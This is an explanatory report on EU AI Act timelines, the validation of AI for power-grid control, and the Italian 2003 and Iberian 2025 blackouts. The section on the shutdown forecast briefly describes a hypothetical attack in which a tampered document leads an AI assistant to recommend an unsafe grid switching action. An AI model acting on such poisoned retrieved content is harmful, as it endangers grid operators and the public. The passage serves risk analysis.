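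EU lawmakers responded by repeatedly extending the deadlines for devices certified under the older rules. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*, based on data to March 2023, reports that notified bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed, but that timelines had since been relaxed. Output kept rising, from about 3,600 certificates in the year to October 2023 to 4,900 the next year and 7,000 the year after. An extension can therefore work if assessors use the time to expand, though these figures don't show whether output would have risen as fast without one.

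The slow checks also had drawbacks. More than half of medical device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the new rules, according to a consultancy study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Some of the dropped products may have been poor, but hospitals probably lost useful ones too.

### Whether the delay was justified

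The Commission and industry argued that companies could not be expected to meet duties before anyone had settled how to show compliance. The European Parliament and Council accepted that keeping the old date could raise costs significantly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* calls the original deadline unrealistic for many businesses without final guidance and standards. A company that designed its own tests in early 2026 might have had to redo them once the standards came out.

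This argument is stronger for medical devices than for credit scoring. A company that makes a high-risk device needs a notified body to assess it, and cannot avoid this by spending more. A credit-scoring company doesn't need a notified body, and harmonised standards are optional, so it could have complied at some cost and with some legal uncertainty. A bank with its own validators would already have had much of the evidence it needed to comply.

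FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split* reports that the delay led European data protection authorities to warn of a regulatory backslide and civil society groups to fear for fundamental rights. For example, if an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant cannot be sure that anyone has assessed the system under the Act.

The delay only partly explains why systems go unchecked. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Most systems in use in August 2026 would therefore have been exempt at first even under the original timetable. The delay extends the exemption to new Annex III systems that reach the market in the following 16 months, and it lets providers of older ones make major changes during that time without an assessment.

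The exemption also supports the critics' complaint that the Omnibus rewards lateness. It applies to a type and model of system, so only the first unit has to be on the market before the deadline. If a vendor sells one copy of a credit-scoring system on 1 December 2027, it can sell 500 more in 2029 without assessing any of them, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches two days later has to do the full assessment. Companies that prepared for 2026 also spent money that slower rivals could save.

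Few credit models can stay unchanged for long, because borrowers and the economy change. But if authorities don't treat retraining on new data as a significant change, the exemption could last for many years. Lawmakers could have set a final date for older systems, as they did for those intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems haven't changed.

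Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the publication of standards. The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, unless the EU postpones them again. This gives companies less reason to hope that slow standards will delay the duties.

### Progress since July 2026

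On 19 October, the Commission announced that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, had been listed in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management. A provider can use it to organise its testing, but will need other standards to determine how accurate or robust a system should be, and those were still in development in October.

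On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Anyone who follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the people who draft the standards decide much of what the law will require in practice.

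It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act since July. The Omnibus should make designation easier because medical notified bodies can reuse documents from their existing designation and, where the device rules allow it, apply for both designations at once. They can also assess AI before getting the new designation if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise. However, they have until 28 January 2028 to apply, and a body that waits until then will leave its national authority only six months to review the application before the duties for medical devices begin.

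A manufacturer that plans to launch an AI device in August 2028 needs to sign with a notified body by February 2027 if its assessment takes 18 months. The Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product rules are not due until 1 August 2027. If the manufacturer launched in July 2028 instead, it would need only the ordinary device certificate and could keep selling the same design without the AI assessment.

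## Testing AI for power-grid operation

The EU's AI Act will let a company that sells an AI safety component for a power grid assess the component itself. An outside assessor would also struggle to assess it, because the errors that matter most on a grid are rare. Hospitals see new cases of sepsis all the time, but a control room can go years without an emergency in which one wrong decision could black out a city.

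### What AI does on the grid today

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal from second to second, so they forecast demand and wind and solar output. Machine learning suits this work because forecasts can be checked against the true figures within hours or days. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, covers forecasting and decision support, in which software gives control-room staff recommendations in real time.

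Other models save computing time. Engineers calculate how much power each line will carry by solving a large set of equations called a power flow. They repeat the calculation for contingencies, such as the loss of a line, because the grid should survive the loss of any single major part. A grid with 5,000 such parts has 5,000 single losses to check but about 12.5 million pairs. Checking every pair would take about two weeks at a tenth of a second each. A neural network trained on solved cases can estimate the results much faster and pick out the worst ones for full calculation. But if it wrongly rates a dangerous pair as safe, nobody runs the full calculation that would reveal the error.

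Some more ambitious tools come from US government research laboratories. NREL describes eGridGPT, a language model for the grid. A PNNL report includes HADREC, an emergency controller based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The industry is interested but cautious. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, concluded from its own trials that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It identified five core needs that an operator must meet to deploy and sustain AI. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, spent over two years on AI in network operation. It thought AI could help with data overload and the mental strain on operators, but also wanted the industry to understand how mature the tools are. NERC,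 which oversees grid reliability in North America, focuses on AI's potential benefits in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, as the US Department of Energy had asked about those. These documents give more evidence of what operators are trying than of how well it works.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. It covers AI in the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies report that predictive models are typically used close to the equipment, while language models are mostly used for office work. Some local controllers already run small trained models for jobs such as load balancing. But the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human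 in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are concerned about invented answers and about tighter coupling, which makes cascading failures more likely.

### Five stages of testing

Suppose a company builds a model that relieves overloaded power lines by lowering one power station's output and raising another's. An error could overload a second line, and overloads can spread, as they did in Italy in 2003. The company can test the model in five stages, each closer to real operation.

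Testing an AI model for power-grid operation would normally start by replaying past data. This works very well for a forecasting model, because yesterday's demand would have been much the same whatever the forecast was. For a model that recommends actions, the records show only what followed from the operators' own decisions, so when the model recommends a different action, testers can't tell which would have worked better. Past data also contains few emergencies.

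In a simulator, engineers can apply the model's recommendation, watch the power flows change, and black out the simulated grid repeatedly. The results depend on how accurate the simulator's equations are, and on its assumptions about thousands of protective devices. The test will also miss any combination of faults that the simulator's designers didn't think of.

Shadow mode tests whether the model can cope with a real grid's broken sensors, late measurements and unrecorded maintenance, and whether it answers quickly enough. CISA and its partners encourage operators to push data out of the control network instead of giving AI a permanent connection into it, an arrangement that suits shadow mode well. But operators still control the grid, so the company again cannot see what effect the model's advice would have had. Shadow mode is also slow because it can only collect evidence in real time.

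Next, the company can show operators the model's advice and let them decide, which tests the people as well as the software. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may miss problems it fails to detect and forget how to run the equipment manually. Operators may quietly correct bad advice at this stage, so good results don't prove that the model is good. The company could ask operators to record their own decision before they see the model's, at least in a sample of cases. If they almost always switch to the model's answer, their approval adds little protection.

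In closed-loop control, the model acts without waiting for approval. This is the only stage on the real grid that shows how the model's actions change the data it receives next, and whether they counteract another automatic controller. Errors now affect customers, so the company would want a staged rollout, perhaps starting with one battery and strict limits on its output. Success with one battery would not show what happens when a hundred respond to the same signal at once.

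Grid operators also have few chances to run such tests. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. It points out that researchers often assume they can run controlled offline experiments, while operators have to keep the service running, have short testing windows and often cannot inspect a vendor's model.

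### How long a test has to run

Suppose the model makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it makes none in n hours is e^(−λn), the same formula that two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use for software that receives a steady stream of inputs. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

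e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because with any higher rate a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication, with n as the number of operations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, write that the rule is very accurate for large n but requires independent trials.

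To show that the model makes fewer than one dangerous error in ten years (87,600 hours), the company needs 30 years of operation without such an error. Thirty control rooms could accumulate this operating time in one year. The last row of the table shows a common requirement for civil aircraft.

| Dangerous errors must be rarer than | Failure-free time in one control room | Failure-free time in 30 control rooms |
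|---|---|---|
| One a year | 3 years | 5 weeks |
| One in 10 years | 30 years | 1 year |
| One in 100 years | 300 years | 10 years |
| One in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 11,400 years |

The figures in the last column hold only if the control rooms' conditions are independent and the model does not change. But neighbouring control rooms have the same heatwaves. If the 30 rooms lie in five regions, and all the rooms in a region face the same conditions, a year of testing provides about five years of evidence instead of 30, enough to rule out only rates above one dangerous error every 20 months. If the vendor also retrains the model every month, each version gets only a month of testing. Even if all 30 rooms were independent, that month would provide two and a half years of evidence, which rules out only rates above 1.2 dangerous errors a year.

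Results from many control rooms may be wrong for a particular one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

A good model can fail the test by bad luck. A model that makes a dangerous error once every 30 years on average is three times better than the ten-year target, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30 years without one. After a single error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 47 years of testing in total, with no second error. The company would probably fix the fault instead, but then it would have a new version to test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a worse fault.

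A target of one dangerous error per control room in ten years is loose if many rooms use the same model, because it allows ten errors a year across 100 rooms. If a regulator wants fewer than one error in ten years across all 100, each room has to be 100 times as reliable. The rooms together also collect evidence 100 times as fast as one room, so the test takes 30 years however many rooms take part.

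Normal grid operation provides very little evidence about the reliability of a model that matters only in emergencies. Testers need about 300 emergencies without a failure to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the model fails in fewer than 1 emergency in 100. At five emergencies a year, that would take about 60 years.

Butler and Finelli considered much stricter targets. They calculated that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, even 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. They call failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million per hour "moderate". The ten-year target for a single control room is in this range, so by their argument, testing for it would take substantial resources but is not hopeless. The regulator's target for 100 rooms is close to the strict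 end of the range.

### What faster simulation can and can't fix

Companies usually fix faults as they find them and hope that the software becomes reliable enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, and the rest take ever longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

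Simulation can cover those years quickly. If the overload model makes a decision every five minutes and a simulator needs one second per decision, one computer can simulate 30 years in about 37 days. Butler and Finelli accept that this works for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. They add that slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and that checking whether the answer is correct also takes time.

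In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the "oracle", the method that decides whether each answer was right. If engineers see a 10% chance that their simulator leaves out a condition that makes the model unsafe, no clean record in the simulator, however long, can make them more than about 90% confident that the model is safe.

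Engineers disagree about whether to quantify software reliability. Some whom Littlewood and Strigini respect consider it a waste of resources that invites self-delusion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Littlewood and Strigini never set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, and Strigini (2025) suggests that when an ambitious claim can't be proved, a similar but more modest one sometimes can.

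Testing a model for five weeks in 30 independent grid control rooms could show that it makes fewer than one dangerous error a year. This may be good enough for a model that advises experienced staff, but not for one that acts on its own.

### Checks, fallbacks and proofs

Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough for systems like those in aircraft. As the title suggests, though, the software may not have to be that reliable by itself. A grid operator can put other protections around an imperfect model.

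One protection is to simulate each recommended action before anybody carries it out. Software runs a full power-flow calculation and rejects the action if it would overload a line or leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of another component. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous action once a year and the check misses 1 in 100 of them. If the misses are unrelated to the model's errors, a dangerous action gets through once every 100 years on average.

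Some errors, however, will affect both the model and the power-flow check. If a sensor reports an open switch as closed, the model may propose a dangerous action and the check will approve it, because both use the same reading. If 5% of dangerous proposals arise this way, one gets through about every 17 years. Butler and Finelli object to a similar assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. They say experiments cannot confirm this at very low failure rates. The check also cannot catch the model's failure to act when it should have. And because an ordinary power flow describes a steady state, the check can miss instability that develops within seconds.

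Even this imperfect check makes testing much easier. With it, the model can meet the ten-year target as long as it makes fewer than one dangerous proposal every seven months. The company could show that in a single control room by running the model in shadow mode for less than two years without a dangerous proposal, instead of 30 years. It would still have to measure how many dangerous proposals the check misses, but it can do that in a simulator with thousands of made-up ones, including some with false sensor readings.

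Operators can also keep a simple controller ready to take over. CISA advises them to have a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Engineers can fully examine a controller with a few fixed rules, such as disconnecting some customers when the grid's frequency drops too low. But something has to detect that the AI has failed, and a plausible wrong answer may not set off any alarm. The simple controller may also be inadequate if the AI has allowed the operator to load lines closer to their limits, because the grid then has less spare capacity than the controller's designers expected. Manual control is also less reliable if staff no longer practise it. Regular drills without the AI would help, but they take up operators' time.

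Formal verification proves that a model's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range, without waiting for rare events to occur. In a common type of neural network, each unit either passes on its signal or outputs zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula, which software can check. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Verification software can rule out most of these in large groups, so it can handle small networks. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so large language models are far too large to verify this way.

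A proof also covers only the requirements that engineers write down. They can easily specify that an AI must never request more power than a station can produce, but specifying that it must never make a blackout more likely would require an accurate mathematical description of the whole grid. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

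### The forecast of a national shutdown

Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on how failures involving AI spread from one system to another "comparatively sparse", and attribute this to the difficulty of observing such cascades. Of the 226 sources they analysed, only 23 dealt with these cascades, while 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence. The counts reflect what researchers have written about, so a low count doesn't mean the risk is small.

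In one hypothetical grid failure, an attacker tampers with a document that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A busy operator accepts the recommendation, and other software reuses the same false information. Each step could happen, but there is too little evidence to estimate the probability of the whole chain.

The consultancy Gartner was more confident, predicting in a February 2026 press release that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. CybersecAsia notes that this was not a formal study with a fully disclosed method. The examples of causes in the accompanying commentary were "a flawed update script or even a misplaced decimal point", which can also bring down systems without AI.

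Gartner's prediction leaves open how much infrastructure has to stop, for how long, and whether a precautionary shutdown would count. In 2021, the operators of the Colonial Pipeline in the US shut it down after a ransomware attack on the company's office systems, while they worked out whether the attack could spread to the controls. If an operator did the same because it suspected a fault in an AI model, Gartner could claim it was right even if the model had worked correctly.

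Gartner's forecast covers 19 G20 countries from February 2026 to the end of 2028, or about 55 country-years. If "will" in the forecast means a 95% chance of at least one shutdown, the rule of three gives an expected three shutdowns in that time, or one every 18 years in each country. Even a 50% chance would require about one every 80 years. These rates are not absurd, but Gartner has not published its method, so nobody can check how it arrived at the forecast.

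## Italy's 2003 blackout and interdependent networks

In the early hours of Sunday 28 September 2003, two Swiss power lines failed within 25 minutes of each other, and all of Italy lost power except Sardinia and a few small areas. No AI model played a part, but the blackout is relevant here because investigators reconstructed it almost second by second and because it became a well-known illustration of a mathematical theory about networks that depend on each other. The official account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

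### From a Swiss tree to a national blackout

At 3 a.m., Italy was using about 27,400 MW and importing a quarter of it, mostly over lines through the Alps. Almost 3,500 MW of the demand came from pumps filling mountain reservoirs, whose water generates power later when it runs back down.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | The Mettlen–Lavorgo line in Switzerland, loaded to about 86% of its limit, sparks to a tree and disconnects |
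| 03:08 | Operators try to reconnect it, but a protective device blocks them because the two ends are too far out of step |
| 03:11 | The Swiss coordination centre phones Rome and asks Italy to import 300 MW less |
| 03:21 | Italy's imports are down by about 300 MW |
| 03:25:21 | The overloaded Sils–Soazza line sparks to a tree and disconnects |
| 03:25:25 | A third Swiss line, now heavily overloaded, disconnects |
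| 03:25:34 | Italy loses its main connections to the rest of Europe |
| 03:28 | Italy's grid collapses |

UCTE concluded that at 3 a.m. the grid could still survive the loss of any single major part, but only because the Swiss operators could count on help from Italy. Under their checklist, they were supposed to phone Rome and ask for the pumps to be stopped. That would have been enough, and Rome could have done it in about five minutes. Instead they asked for the 300 MW. The operators didn't know that the Sils–Soazza line could carry its overload for only about 15 minutes, and it stayed in service for 24 minutes.

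The Swiss centre says that during the call it told the Italian operator about the lost line and the overload, but the Italian operator says it heard only the request for a 300 MW cut. Neither gave the investigators a recording. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, complained that Italy reacted too slowly and called the reasons in UCTE's interim report "merely the trigger". UCTE calculated that a 300 MW cut could have saved the overloaded line if it had come within 15 minutes of the first failure and nothing else had gone wrong. Neither side knew about this deadline, and the call came nine minutes after the first failure, which left the Italian operator about six minutes to make the cut.

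Once cut off, Italy had 6,646 MW less power than it needed. When generation falls short of demand, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 Hz. Automatic relays disconnected pumps and customers using about 10,900 MW, well over the lost imports. The grid still collapsed because Italy's own power stations were also shutting down, removing about 7,500 MW more. In the seconds before the separation, voltage in the north had fallen sharply and disrupted the equipment that keeps power stations running. When the frequency reached 47.5 Hz, most of the remaining generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage.

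*The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) attributes the collapse to automatic disconnection that could not remove enough demand. This fits UCTE's figures, which leave a final gap of at least 1,900 MW. Much of the demand at that hour came from customers exempt from disconnection under the emergency plan. But the gap would also have closed if more power stations had stayed on. In May 1993, most of Italy was cut off with a shortage of 4,100 MW, and the same emergency measures stabilised the grid at about 48.8 Hz. That shortage was smaller than the initial one in 2003, and voltage did not collapse.

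### How one lost line overloads the next

When a line disconnects, its power immediately moves to other routes. The laws of electricity determine how much each route gets, regardless of its spare capacity.

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side, and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 60 MW and one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and keep working. If each carries 70 MW, the other two have to carry 105 MW each. One of them eventually fails, and the last line has to carry all 210 MW. In general, n identical lines can survive the loss of one only if each is loaded to at most (n − 1)/n of its capacity. With three lines, the limit is 67%, so a small increase in normal load can mean that losing one line leads to losing all three.

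Real lines differ, and when one fails, the nearest often takes on the most extra power. After the first failure, the Sils–Soazza line carried about 110% of its rated capacity. The heat in a line grows with the square of the current, so 10% more current produces 21% more heat. The metal expands over several minutes and the line sags towards the trees, which gave the operators some time to respond. After the second failure, the overloads were so large that protective devices disconnected the remaining lines within seconds.

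UCTE traces the thin margins to electricity trading. Countries had built the connections mainly to help each other in emergencies, but traders were using them to move cheap power to Italy whenever capacity allowed. The Alpine lines were therefore heavily loaded even at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when demand was near its weekly low.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), a preprint of a 2010 *Nature* paper, models a different kind of cascade, in two networks such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station depends on one particular computer, which in turn depends on that station. To keep working, a node (a station or a computer) must also belong to its network's giant component, the largest connected part.

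The cascade starts with the random removal of some power stations, which also stops their computers. Some surviving stations are now cut off from the giant component of the power network, so they and their computers fail too. The loss of those computers breaks up the computer network further, and the newly isolated computers fail along with their stations. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until a round causes no new ones.

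The mathematics is short for random networks, in which any two nodes are equally likely to be connected. Let k be the average number of connections per node (its degree), p the share of nodes left after the initial removal, and M the share still working at the end. In a single network, a node works if it was not removed and at least one of its connections leads to the giant component:

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))

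This has a solution above zero only if p is greater than 1/k. In the coupled pair, a node and its partner both need such a connection, so the bracket appears twice:

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))²

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When M is small, the bracket is roughly kM. In the single network, the right-hand side is then about pkM, which can equal M however small M is, so the giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the pair, the right-hand side is about p(kM)², which is far smaller than M, so a small working core cannot sustain itself. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the pair needs p to be at least 2.4554/k. At that point the working share is still 1.2564/k, but slightly more damage reduces it to zero.

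With k = 4, the single network keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes are removed. The pair collapses once about 39% are removed, and 31% of nodes are still working just before the collapse. The next table shows two cascades, one on each side of that threshold.

| Share of nodes still working | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial removal | 70% | 60% |
| Stage 1 | 65% | 53% |
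| Stage 2 | 59% | 43% |
| Stage 3 | 57% | 39% |
| Stage 4 | 56% | 36% |
| Stage 8 | 56% | 30% |
| End | 56% | 0% |

After 40% of its nodes are removed, a single network would stop losing nodes at stage 1, with 53% still working. The coupled pair keeps losing nodes until none are left at about stage 15. Losses are small for several stages in the middle, so an observer could easily think the worst was over.

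Buldyrev and colleagues also found that large hubs stop protecting a network against random failures when it is coupled to another. A single network with a few large hubs usually survives random failures, because most of them hit nodes with few connections. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on one of these minor nodes in the other network and fail when it does.

### Did anything like this happen in Italy?

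*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later account of the theory, describes power stations shutting down because the servers connected to them have failed. UCTE's timeline contains no such step before the blackout. Lines disconnected because of overloads and loss of synchronism, and power stations shut down because of problems such as low voltage, falling frequency and overheated exhaust gases. Local protective equipment responds to all of these conditions without a central computer. The collapse took two and a half minutes after separation.

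Communications did fail later. From 06:31, three hours after the blackout began, the control centre in Rome could not see data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome. From 08:50 it could not see data from Naples and Palermo either, and most of these connections stayed down until after 13:00. Staff had to travel to substations and take orders by phone. UCTE thought the first outage had little effect on the restoration time but that the second complicated work in the south. Power and communications therefore depended on each other, but this slowed the recovery and did not cause the collapse.

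The most important communication before the blackout was a phone call, and the phone line worked. UCTE recommended that neighbouring grid operators exchange more live data. This means coupling their systems more closely, which can only do harm in the model above.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014, a preprint of a paper published in 2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues objected that such models spread failures by a mechanism that real grids do not have. The simple models pass failures along connections like an infection, whereas in a real grid a failed line can overload another line far away. The power grid alone was much more vulnerable in the more realistic model than in the simple one. When they added a communication network, however, closer coupling usually reduced the risk, because operators could see an overload and relieve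 it.

The disagreement is about what a power station does when it loses its control link. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), coupling helps if the station keeps running and does harm if it shuts down. Engineers can test how each station responds by disconnecting its link during planned maintenance. The simple theory is therefore useful as a warning about badly designed equipment, but it does not predict well how a grid behaves when its stations can run without instructions.

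Connections between similar networks can also both help and harm. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) modelled two linked power grids that pass extra load to each other. Adding some links made a cascade through more than half of one grid 70% less likely, because the neighbour could absorb load. Beyond a certain point, more links raised the risk again, because trouble in the neighbouring grid could spread more easily. Italy had benefited from its links for decades before the 2003 blackout.

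### Backup power

Dependency is rarely complete, since many telephone exchanges have batteries and some power stations can run without outside control. Suppose only a share q of the pairs depend on each other and the rest have backup. The formula becomes

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))(1 − qe^(−kM))

With k = 4 and backup for half the pairs, the networks survive until about 54% of nodes are gone, compared with 39% without backup. If at least two-thirds of pairs have backup, the networks fail gradually rather than suddenly. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit without protecting every site.

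But four hours of battery backup keeps q low for only four hours, and the last Italian customers waited more than 18 hours for power. The three-hour delay before Rome lost its data would be consistent with batteries running out, though UCTE does not give the cause. Backup equipment can also fail when needed. Attempts to disconnect power station units from the grid and keep them running, so that they could help restart it, succeeded for only eight of 31 units.

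### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. The European operators' association, now called ENTSO-E, published its expert panel's findings in March 2026. The panel did not list AI among the causes. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on those findings, calls the outage the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

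Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. That morning, voltage and power flows had been swinging across the grid. French and Spanish operators damped the swings, but their measures left some lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

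At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed almost at once by 928 MW across five provinces. As plants disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed more plants past their limits. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its ordinary lines to France and Morocco.

Automatic systems then disconnected customers, as they had in Italy. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that frequency had fallen to 48 Hz. But this defence is designed for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. ENTSO-E concluded that the defence could not have stopped a blackout of this kind.

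### Plants that did not behave as assumed

Several kinds of equipment contributed to the voltage rise. Under Spanish rules, conventional power stations were supposed to follow a reactive power target at least 75% of the time. Some did not, and they faced no financial penalty. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Operators switched the shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

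The protective settings were worse. Power Magazine reports that some plants were set to disconnect below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and that some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The rules also left little margin, since Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV at times, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could not monitor them.

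It is difficult to say how much the wrong settings contributed. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the report's description of a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. If the voltage had kept rising, correct settings might only have delayed the collapse.

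The settings still matter for validating control-room AI, because a simulator in which every plant follows the rules will show plants staying connected when in reality they would disconnect. Italy had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2003, when five generators totalling 620 MW disconnected early because their frequency limits were too cautious.

Checking plants' settings is much easier than testing a model for rare emergencies. If 10% of plants have a wrong setting, an inspector who checks 30 plants at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Operators can also compare recordings from small disturbances with what their simulator predicted. Inspectors would have to repeat the checks, since owners replace equipment and change settings. They would also need to check equipment from more than one manufacturer, because plants with the same faulty default setting can all disconnect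 at the same voltage.

Records of past violations would not have been enough to find the problem. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces part of the final report, which states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, and by then the grid had collapsed.

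The blackout quickly stopped electric trains, cut off mobile service and forced hospitals onto generators. These effects came too late to feed back into the collapse, because only 24 seconds passed between the loss near Granada and the separation from France and Morocco. As in Italy, they mattered more for the recovery, and the panel's recommendations on restoration cover communications as well as power stations that can start without outside power.

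### Data centres that leave the grid

Data centres, including those that run AI models, depend on the grid for power. Where there are enough data centres, the grid also depends on them to keep drawing power. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at nearly the same moment. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which its operators had not anticipated, according to NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*.

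The grid's equipment worked properly. Power Magazine describes six short faults, each cleared within 66 milliseconds, that made the local voltage dip to between 25% and 40% of normal. The data centres' own protective equipment disconnected them from the grid. Many of these systems count voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, keep the data centre on backup power until somebody switches it back. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the demand did not return for hours.

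When demand drops suddenly, frequency rises because generators are producing too much power, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners have long prepared for the loss of large power stations but not for losing this much demand at once. In Virginia, frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, from a normal 60 Hz, and voltage rose to 7% above its reference value. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports it. NERC did not consider the voltage dangerous.

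The data centres disconnected for the same reason, so this was a common-mode failure. It could start a cascade if the higher voltage disconnected power stations, as happened in Spain. Backup power protects the data centres' customers from faults on the grid, but in this case it caused the grid's problem. The grid and the data centres would both be better off if 60 data centres ran on batteries during the dip and reconnected within seconds.

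The events are getting larger. Another in February 2025 removed about 1,500 MW of demand according to the grid operator PJM, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer, quoted in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power after a single fault in the area of Dominion, northern Virginia's main utility. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such event PJM has had. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

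In response to the 2024 event, NERC published its review and set up a task force on large loads. According to *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025), NERC was still considering in March 2025 whether to require large power users to register with it and whether its reliability standards needed new connection requirements. In a report that June, NERC warned that data centres were growing faster than the power stations and lines needed to supply them.

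A connection requirement would also need a suitable test. In July 2024, about 1,260 of the 1,500 MW dropped off only at the third voltage dip, so a test with a single dip would have passed most of that demand. Testers would have to apply several dips in quick succession and then check that the data centre returns to grid power automatically.

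## The 2010 flash crash and trading by similar models

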